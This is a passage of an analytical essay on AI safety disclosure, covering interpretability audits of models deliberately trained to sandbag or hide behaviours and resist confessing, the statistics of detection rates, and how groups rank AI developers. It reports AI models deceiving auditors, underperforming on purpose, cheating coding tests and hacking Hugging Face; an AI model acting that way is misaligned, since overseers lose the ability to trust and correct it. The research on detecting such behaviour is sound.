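It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

The probes did better than the black-box methods, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms over the harmless models' odd habits, and the blue team found the readings hard to trust. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test worked best. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models but sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Like other retraining, it is a white-box method but not an interpretability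 one.

Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice round. They also made the game hard on purpose. Their red team directly trained models to underperform, as a malicious developer might, whereas a model that started sandbagging on its own might show signs of it in its written reasoning.

### White-box tools against good questions

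Games with human teams are slow and hard to repeat, so the newer benchmarks use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models), investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

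The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many different openings for a text, without the usual chat format, and the model under investigation continued them. The next two tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 per cent, were also black-box and used a helper model. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, because the auditor rarely used them well.

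The effect of the white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating answers that reveal nothing | 6.7 points better |
| From conversations showing it | By imitating answers that reveal nothing | About the same |
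| From documents describing it | Also by being penalised for confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations showing it | Also by being penalised for confessions | 3.8 points worse |

A white-box tool made a large difference in one case, where some of the models were quietly sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the auditor noticed this scepticism in one of 16 attempts on the version trained on documents. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in words as Anthropic's verbalizer does, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

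An auditor can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable auditors may make better use of such evidence, which is the best reason not to treat their ranking of the tools as final.

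Zhong and colleagues studied a problem that affects all such comparisons. If a model will explain itself truthfully when asked the right way, a white-box tool may appear to reveal something that a good question would also have revealed. They trained 720 models on known decision rules and varied how the models explained themselves. Some explained the true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI auditor received ten of each model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

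Their mathematical result gives an upper limit on how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. *D* is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, *V* is the model's explanation and *W* is the tool's output. *I* measures how much information *W* adds about the model's decision *Y* on a new case *X*, for someone who already has *D* and *V*. If the explanation already contains everything the tool would add, *I* is zero and the tool can't help.

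The experiment's results were consistent with this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure something close to causation, because they estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method behind Amodei's Dallas example, gave no reliable benefit.

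The models were small and the rules artificial, so the exact gain probably doesn't carry over to a frontier model. But white-box tools did help, though not very much, in the situation that worries Amodei, where a model's account of itself is misleading.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these experiments used model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Szablewski and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a developer could measure its tools' detection rate on model organisms and apply it to the model it wants to release.

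Researchers gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to plant each quirk, and adjusted the training until the resulting versions of the model showed it about equally often. The success of interpretability tools in finding the quirk still varied widely with the training method, and in most cases no method consistently made it easiest or hardest to find.

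Two cases were partial exceptions. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original post-training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise than adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder to find when the model had learned it by training on another model's answers. If natural flaws resemble these cases, the usual benchmarks overstate how well interpretability works.

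*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the pattern can depend on the flaw. When the planted flaw was gender bias, a white-box tool uncovered less of it in models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality. For planted race bias, it uncovered more in models that were more accurate in their subject area. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures tools by how much they help an AI agent, but says it is unclear whether such gains carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

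When a developer tests an interpretability tool by planting flaws in a model, the share the tool finds is still worth publishing, provided the developer says how it planted them. If the tool can't find planted flaws, there is little reason to trust it to find flaws that arose by accident.

### Why the detection rate matters

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10 per cent of models like the one under test have a hidden objective. Suppose also that the test catches 60 per cent of those models and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 such models, 40 of the 100 with a hidden objective would pass the test, as would 855 of the 900 without one. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 895 chance, or about 4.5 per cent, of having a hidden objective.

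In general, if *d* is the detection rate:

chance after a clean result = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9 × 0.95)

| Share of real cases the test catches | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

A test that catches 5 per cent of real cases provides no evidence here, because it flags both kinds of model equally often. Yet the statement "we examined the model's internals and found no sign of a hidden objective" would be true for every row of the table. A reader who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell whether to lower the estimate to about 1 per cent or leave it at 10 per cent.

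An alarm is more informative than a clean result unless the test is nearly worthless. It is also easier to follow up, because the developer can look for the behaviour the alarm points to. This is a reason to value Anthropic's published findings about reckless actions and cover-ups, even though nobody knows what else its tools missed.

None of the experiments above provides both numbers the calculation needs. All 56 AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues included harmless models, but too few to estimate either rate. AuditBench does show how much the detection rate could vary. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. If the other invented numbers stay the same, a clean result would leave a 5.4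 per cent chance of a hidden objective at the higher rate and 8.3 per cent at the lower. Even these success rates are generous, because AuditBench counted a success if any of ten guesses was right, and a real auditor wouldn't be told which guess was correct.

Developers sometimes publish only part of what a reader needs to judge an interpretability tool. Anthropic's check of its verbalizer on staff coding sessions gave some idea of how often it wrongly reports that a model is aware of being tested, but not of how often it misses that awareness.

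### Interpretability as a test set

Amodei values interpretability tools as an independent check, much like a hidden test set, though he doesn't claim that current tools can prove a model safe. The usual methods of making a model behave well, such as training it on human feedback, may teach it to appear aligned without being so. The model's internals may still reveal this if nobody has trained the model on them.

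He concludes from this that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results, because the model could learn to produce good readings. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the results too often while adjusting the training, because each adjustment leaks a little information about the test into the model, though much more slowly than direct training would.

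The invented example shows how repeated use weakens a test even when the model learns nothing from it. Suppose the test catches 60 per cent of real cases, and the developer retrains after each alarm, tests up to three times, and releases the first version that passes. In the worst case, retraining never removes the hidden objective and only changes whether the test detects it. A model with a hidden objective then has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing within three tests. Almost every harmless model passes too, so a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective only from 10 to 8 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent after a single test. Real retraining often fixes the problem, so this worst case overstates the effect, but a reader would still want to know how many times the developer ran the test before publishing a result.

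Following Amodei's advice doesn't guarantee that the check stays independent. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models by penalising confessions in their written answers, but didn't train against any white-box tool. On those models, the tools still did more harm than good. That may be partly because the auditor relies on conversation to follow up what a tool suggests. Still, training on outputs alone seems to be able to make a model's internals less useful to an auditor.

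### Nanda's case for several imperfect checks

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and worked on its study of sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), written partly in response to Amodei's essay, he explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but argues that people who raise this problem don't hold interpretability to the same standard, even though its tools also produce errors and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to rule out deception. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects that neither white-box nor black-box methods will achieve this for AI far smarter than people without a major breakthrough.

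One reader of the post objected that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, black-box tests can't distinguish them, so some situations require white-box evidence, however imperfect. This is right, but Nanda can accept it, since he wants to keep interpretability as one of several checks. Another reader suggested that developers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That would be easier than proving its absence, but the comparison works only if the tools detect deception equally well in each generation. Nanda doubts that they would be that dependable. When someone mentioned a probe that had detected deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, he replied that he would be "shocked" if probes exceeded 99 per cent in unfamiliar situations on new models.

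The invented example supports his preference for several checks. If two tests each catch 60 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, two clean results reduce the chance of a hidden objective to about 1.9 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent after one clean result. If both tests always give the same result, the second adds nothing. A mediocre white-box test may therefore be worth more than another good black-box test, provided it catches cases that the behavioural tests miss. This is close to Amodei's point about independence, and Nanda later added a note saying that Amodei's essay doesn't go as far as the claim Nanda had set out to refute.

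Nanda's own team has since moved towards simpler tools. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said it had given up reverse-engineering whole models in favour of work it could test on concrete safety tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called probes a "really boring technique" that works. A rule that rewarded developers for using sophisticated interpretability methods could therefore push them towards less effective tools.

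### Regulating a system nobody understands

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, doubts that interpretability should be so central. He told VentureBeat that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He considers it a fallacy that people must fully understand how a system works inside before they can use or regulate it responsibly. For most technologies, what matters is reliable performance under real conditions. Many effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers, work without anyone looking inside the model.

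This is persuasive for misuse, because if a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon, it matters little which features were active when the model wrote them. Amodei could reply that deception is different, because a model's awareness that it is being tested makes test results a poor guide to its behavior in real use. Kapoor's standard would then require evidence from real use, some of which arrives only after release. A developer can collect some of it earlier by letting its own staff use the model, as Anthropic does, and can limit what the model can do while evidence accumulates. Kapoor is probably right that regulators don't need interpretability to act, but without it they would lose one of the few sources of direct evidence about whether a model behaves well only when tested.

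Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, raise the more practical objection that "detection is not prevention". A developer can discover that its model breaks a rule while internally representing the action as forbidden, report this in the system card, and release the model anyway. The best reply is that a developer that detects a problem before release still has a chance to prevent harm by retraining the model, restricting it or holding it back. Amodei imagines something like this when he describes doctors who scan a patient, treat the disease and scan again.

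But each time a developer uses a test's results to repair the model, the test becomes a less independent check. The developer could use some interpretability tools to guide the repairs and save others for a final check, much as machine-learning researchers hold back some of their data for testing. It would then have to state in its system card which tools it had saved, and what it did if the final check found a problem.

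## What safety effort is, and why a report does not reveal it

Amodei wanted disclosure to show which companies behave more responsibly. To judge that, outsiders would have to know how hard each developer had tried, even if they already knew how well its tests worked. Safety effort consists of resources and care. The resources are mainly computing power, staff time, money and the delays a developer accepts. Care is harder to count, and includes, for instance, whether anyone follows up an odd test result two days before a launch.

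How safety effort is judged also depends on what it is measured against. Suppose one developer spends $600 million of a $10 billion research budget on safety, and another spends $200 million of $1 billion. The first spends three times as much, but the second spends a larger share of its budget, 20 per cent compared with 6. If responsibility means willingness to sacrifice, the second looks better. If the first developer's models are far more dangerous, even $600 million may be too little. Amodei's argument doesn't make clear which comparison he meant.

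### What effort is not

A small, weak model may be harmless even if nobody tested it, while a very capable model may be more dangerous even if its developer worked hard to make it safe. Customers who only want a safe product needn't care about effort, but it matters to anyone trying to predict how the developer will treat its next model.

Effort also differs from skill. In the AuditBench experiments, the same AI auditor with the same number of attempts succeeded far more often with the best tool than with an ordinary chat interface. A developer that picked the worse tool might have tried just as hard. Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge their skill. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that they often disclose which safeguards they use but not how well the safeguards work.

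Candour is also separate from effort, since a company can work hard on safety and publish little about it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They concede that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them. They think outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

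A document's length is the worst guide to a company's safety effort. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share sale devotes roughly 80 of its 261 pages to risk factors and 48 to the business, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Companies write such sections largely to protect themselves against shareholders' lawsuits. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies write about AI in their annual reports, warns that a company may disclose more because it faces more scrutiny or has better investor relations. A company that writes little may have overlooked the risk, may have decided not to mention it, or may have no significant exposure to it.

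### Measuring effort directly

Compute (computing power) is the measure of safety effort that has come closest to being published regularly. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposed that companies disclose how much they spend on compute each quarter for each stage of training, for safety work and for serving customers. Anthropic began to disclose its compute use in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work.

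That figure depends on what counts as safety work. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Suppose, as an illustration, that such work took up another 10 per cent of research compute. The safety share would be 6 per cent under Anthropic's rule, 11 per cent if the shared work were split evenly, and 16 per cent if all of it counted as safety. Interpretability is hard to classify because Amodei hopes it will both make models safer and give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

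*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cautions that such figures may not be comparable between companies, because they organise their research differently. It suggests using software to sort computing jobs into categories, but companies would still have to agree on the categories. Companies also have a strong reason to keep the data secret, since it reveals their resources and productivity to competitors. Published figures are also easy to misread. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety work.

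A pledge to use compute for safety is weaker evidence of safety effort than a record of compute used. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of its original stock would be only 1.25 per cent of what it had four years later.

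Companies publish even less about money and staff. Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose how much the company has spent on safety research, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that companies rarely publish how much they spend protecting their model weights. The later, public prospectus gives a total of about 5,300 employees, according to Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A count of safety staff would be more useful, but companies could raise it by changing job titles.

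System cards sometimes report how long testing took. The one for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describes a 24-hour review before wide internal use. But duration doesn't show how much work was done, because a week of automated tests on thousands of chips can involve more work than a month of tests on a few.

Delays and cancelled releases are better evidence of safety effort in one respect, because the company gives up time or revenue. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell how long such a delay was or whether the model would have been late anyway. A pause may also follow from an earlier lack of care. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, but a company that had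 prevented the attack would have had no such pause to report.

Some delays aren't the developer's choice. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026. That suspension isn't evidence of how much effort Anthropic put into safety. Cancelled releases are the hardest to count because outsiders usually don't know what a company had planned to release.

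What a company discloses also depends on who is reading. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors may see less of its effort than regulators do.

### Four firms and one equation

Since direct measures are scarce, readers are likely to judge effort by the problems a developer reports. The number of reported problems depends on three things:

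problems reported = problems present × share found × share reported

The share found depends on effort, though also on skill and on how well hidden the problems are. The share reported is candour. Here are four invented firms, assumed to be equally skilled:

| Firm | Problems present | Share found | Share reported | Problems reported | Left if the firm fixes all it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
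| A | 20 | 80% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 80% | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 20% | 100% | 4 | 16 |
| D (weaker model) | 5 | 80% | 100% | 4 | 1 |

Firm A searches as hard as any other firm and reports everything, yet it looks worst. Firms B, C and D look the same, although B conceals most of its findings, C barely searches, and D has a weaker model with fewer problems to find. After repairs, C's model still has 16 times as many problems as D's.

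Statisticians call this an identification problem. The reader has one number and three unknowns, so many explanations fit equally well. More reports of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would reversing the ranking to reward firms that report more problems. A fifth firm that has 80 problems, finds 20 per cent of them and reports all it finds would also report 16. It would tie with A while leaving 64 problems in its model.

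The equation is a simplification, because real problems differ in severity and a system card contains more than a count. But evidence from medicine suggests that a reported number can depend mainly on the share of problems found. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reviews studies of blood clots in patients with brain injuries. When doctors tested only patients with a clinical reason for a test, they found clots in 5.5 per cent. The figure was 15.1 per cent with one routine scan on the seventh day and 20.7 per cent with scans twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so other differences may have contributed. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits reported higher infection rates, so a patient who chose the hospital with the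 fewest reported infections might have chosen the one with the weakest audits.

The Future of Life Institute, which compares AI developers, acknowledges that it is hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies only on what they publish, on the grounds that this is fairer because companies control their own scores. The rule is fair in that it applies equally to every company, but if reported problems count against a company, it rewards B for its silence and penalises A.

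### What would tell the firms apart

The number of tests can show that C tested less. If A, B and D each ran 10,000 distinct scenarios and C ran 500, C's low count of problems would look much less impressive. This works only if the scenarios are comparable, because C could also produce 10,000 slight variations of one easy test.

A detection rate on planted problems is better, though testers may find planted problems more easily than natural ones. Each firm plants 50 problems in copies of its model and publishes how many its testers find. The testers at A, B and D find 40, and those at C find 10. A reader can divide each firm's reported problems by its detection rate to estimate the total. This gives 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 for C and 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 for B and D, which is right for D but far too low for B. Without further evidence, a reader still cannot tell B from a firm with a safer model.

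To catch B, someone outside the firm has to search the same model and compare the findings with the firm's report. If the outsiders' search is independent of the firm's, the share of their findings that the report already contains should roughly equal the share found times the share reported. Together, these facts separate all four firms:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
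| Planted problems found | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Outsiders' findings already in the report | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

For B, the reader divides 20 per cent by 80 per cent and learns that the firm reported only a quarter of the problems it found. Dividing the 4 reported problems by 20 per cent gives the true total of 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. The estimated total number of problems is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy ones, which is likely when outsiders use the developer's own tools.

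Many other additions to a report would not make the firms easier to tell apart. Longer descriptions of the four reported problems would help other developers learn from them, but wouldn't show what B left out or what C missed. Activity figures can have the same weakness. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. Most companies don't publish the number of checks as well as the number of blocks. But a rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often the monitor catches bad actions planted to test it.

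### Tests and thresholds that developers choose

The four firms were at least looking for the same kinds of problem. Real developers choose their own tests, sometimes for good reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had tested versions of GPT-5.5 that don't refuse requests, but had not tested how harmful the model could become if fine-tuned to excel at dangerous tasks. OpenAI considers this appropriate because it doesn't release GPT-5.5's weights, so it expects misuse to come through its own platform. It did run the fine-tuning test on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, for biological and cyber capabilities.

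This is a reasonable defence. A rival that ran the extra test on a closed model would have spent more, but possibly on the wrong thing. An outsider who counts types of test would credit the rival with more effort without knowing whether the test was useful. But a company that wanted to save money could give the same explanation as OpenAI, and the outsider would have to judge whether the explanation fit that company's model.

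Developers also set the thresholds above which a score counts as a problem. If two models score 60 per cent on the same dangerous task, a developer with a threshold of 50 per cent reports a breach and one with a threshold of 70 per cent doesn't. Stelling and colleagues admit that they would give a company credit for defining thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch dangerous abilities in time. They also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but without them readers had no fixed standard for judging the model.

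### Stronger models need more effort

Equal effort doesn't produce equal safety if one company's model is more capable. Gan builds this into a mathematical model in which danger rises with capability, while safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces it:

danger = danger at this level of capability × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. In the baseline case, a developer that spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety adds about 0.086 a month, so it needs eight months to halve the danger. Extra compute has diminishing returns:

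speed of learning, relative to a 5% share = ½ + ½ × √(share ÷ 5%)

If a company's models improve so quickly that the underlying danger doubles every four months, the company has to learn twice as fast as in the baseline to keep the actual danger constant. The square root must therefore equal 3, which requires nine times the baseline compute share, or 45 per cent. If the underlying danger doubles every eight months instead, the company needs 5 per cent to keep the actual danger constant.

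Gan takes the numbers from a scenario and from assumptions, so they don't show what any real company should spend. But the reasoning applies wherever danger grows with capability and safety research has diminishing returns. A leading developer that spends 10 per cent of its compute on safety may be making its models more dangerous every month, while a slower rival spends 5 per cent and its safety work keeps pace with its models' capabilities. The leader makes more effort by this measure, yet one could fairly call the rival more responsible, because it advances no faster than it can make its models safe.

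### Detail as a costly signal

A defender of disclosure can reply that readers have details of the testing as well as a count of problems. A company that did little testing would find it hard to invent the steering experiments in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, with their control directions and awkward results. Such detail would then be what economists call a costly signal, because a company that did the work could provide it more easily than one that didn't.

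Whether this holds depends on costs and benefits. Let *w* be the cost of writing a detailed report, *b* the benefit of being believed, *q* the chance that someone exposes a fake, and *L* the loss if that happens. A detailed report distinguishes real work from fakes if

*w* < *b* < *w* + *qL*

The first inequality makes the report worth writing for a company that did the work, and the second makes faking one unprofitable. Suppose writing the report costs $1 million, being believed is worth $10 million, and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent. If the only penalty is a single $1 million fine, the most California can impose per violation, faking costs $1.1 million on average, far less than the $10 million from being believed. If exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost business and lawsuits, faking costs $21 million on average and is no longer profitable. The company might then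 run the tests instead, which is the outcome Amodei hopes for. If the tests cost $5 million, they and the report together cost $6 million and earn $10 million.

Detail is a useful signal of safety effort when someone could contradict it, such as an employee, a government tester or a researcher who can repeat the experiment. Specific facts, such as which version of the model the testers examined and how many attempts they made, are better evidence than length, which is a poor signal now that AI models can write hundreds of pages for little money.

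Even then, the signal has two weaknesses. First, it supports only what the company included. Firm B could describe its four reported problems in full detail and never mention the other twelve it found. Second, *w* includes the cost of disclosing problems. Firm A has 16 to describe, and each could bring bad press or become evidence in a lawsuit. If that adds $12 million to the cost of its report, A loses money by publishing, while D, with only four problems, may still gain. Detail would then favour the firm with fewer problems to disclose, even though both searched equally hard.

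Coarse judgements are safer than fine ones because they can hold even when some companies are more candid than others. Suppose every company describes at least half the tests it runs. One that describes 40 tests ran between 40 and 80, and one that describes 50 ran between 50 and 100. These ranges overlap too much to justify ranking the second company above the first. But a company that describes two tests ran at most four, which is fewer than either of the others, though its tests were not necessarily worse.

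This reasoning fails if companies can disclose as little as they like, because a company that describes two tests may have run 80. A law can set a minimum by requiring every developer to list the tests it ran, with penalties large enough to deter omissions. Without such a law, readers learn most from a missing report when the company had promised to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Readers couldn't tell from this how much xAI had tested the model, but they learned how far to rely on its promises to report.

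## Rankings of developers made from published documents

Several groups already compare developers using what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute grades them on overall safety. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scores their safety frameworks. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score how much the developers disclose. Among the leading developers, Anthropic comes first in all three rankings. That could mean it makes the most effort, or just that it writes the fullest documents. Which is more plausible depends on what each group counted.

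### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains closest to their own field. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

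| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
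| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall grade combines documents, promises, practice and outcomes. Safety Frameworks covers promises. Risk Assessment covers practice, though mostly as companies describe it in their own system cards. Current Harms covers outcomes, such as scores on outside safety benchmarks and lawsuits over users' deaths, as well as the company's military work. Information Sharing includes political positions, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. It also includes whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company that tests its models with great care could still lose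 marks on both indicators.

The six domains count equally, so Risk Assessment, the one about testing before release, makes up only a sixth of the overall score.

Interpretability makes up much less of the score. None of the Risk Assessment indicators covers whether a company examined the internals of the model it was about to release. Interpretability appears by name only in an indicator on published safety research, one of four under Existential Safety. If a reviewer weighted those four equally, all of a company's safety research would account for about 4 per cent of its overall score. On the ladder of interpretability use, that indicator rewards level (a), having a research team that publishes, but not the levels that concern a particular model. Interpretability may even have lowered Anthropic's score, since one reviewer objected to it as a main safety strategy because it directs attention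 to the model's internals, "by construction ignoring operational context".

The choice of model also affects a ranking. For Risk Assessment, the institute summarised Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the card for Mythos Preview, which has 30-odd pages of white-box findings. Reviewers also complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on its selected model. That is true of Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6 and on a snapshot of Mythos Preview. A randomised laboratory trial with novices had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer using Opus 4.7 is right to care about that model, but judging a company by a single model can overstate or understate its effort.

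### How much the grades depend on the weights

The order of the top four developers hardly depends on how the domains are weighted. In each of the six domains, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's.

Only Risk Assessment, the domain nearest to Amodei's proposal, complicates Anthropic's first place overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there, but the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI first because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a more varied group of outside testers. The institute appears to round down, since it gave a score of 2.66 a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. If it rounds domain scores the same way, Anthropic and OpenAI both scored between 2.3 and 2.7, so OpenAI leads by less than 0.4. Risk Assessment would then have to count for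 more than half of the overall score for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic. Anthropic's first place is therefore secure as a summary of these six domains, but the same evidence favors OpenAI if the only question is which company tests its models best.

The order is fragile lower in the ranking. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall, yet xAI has the better grade in both Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. Z.ai's lead comes from Current Harms, where reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images, including of minors. Without that domain, Z.ai would average between 0.66 and 0.72 and xAI between 0.64 and 0.78, so the published letter grades are too coarse to show which would be ahead.

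Small differences in the overall score mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the C+ boundary of 2.3, and the institute gives the company a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI one full letter grade higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, roughly enough for the C+. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is even smaller, at 0.01. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how far the reviewers disagreed.

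### Does the index punish candour?

In Risk Assessment, the reviewers seem to have avoided rewarding companies for withholding test results. xAI reported in its card for Grok 4.1 that the model had become more manipulative and more deceptive, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's testing. xAI still got a D-, while Z.ai, which gave no details of its risk tests for GLM-5, got an F.

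OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal use, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then made a key recommendation that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which hadn't disclosed when their external tests took place, received no such recommendation. OpenAI still led the domain, so its candour probably lowered its score only slightly. But a company's communications staff might notice that the institute criticised only the company that disclosed this information.

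The reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. Both remarks are accurate, but an averaged grade does not show how they differ.

### SaferAI's scores for promises

SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered everything a company published, including system cards and research papers. In a later study done at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed only safety frameworks. They argue that a framework is a formal commitment, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did only once. They also thought that counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more, and that system cards vary too much in detail, even within one company. SaferAI still publishes its framework ratings online and last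 updated them in July 2026.

The study scores companies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company can earn from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and one that "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that firmly commits to it. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a particular judgement.

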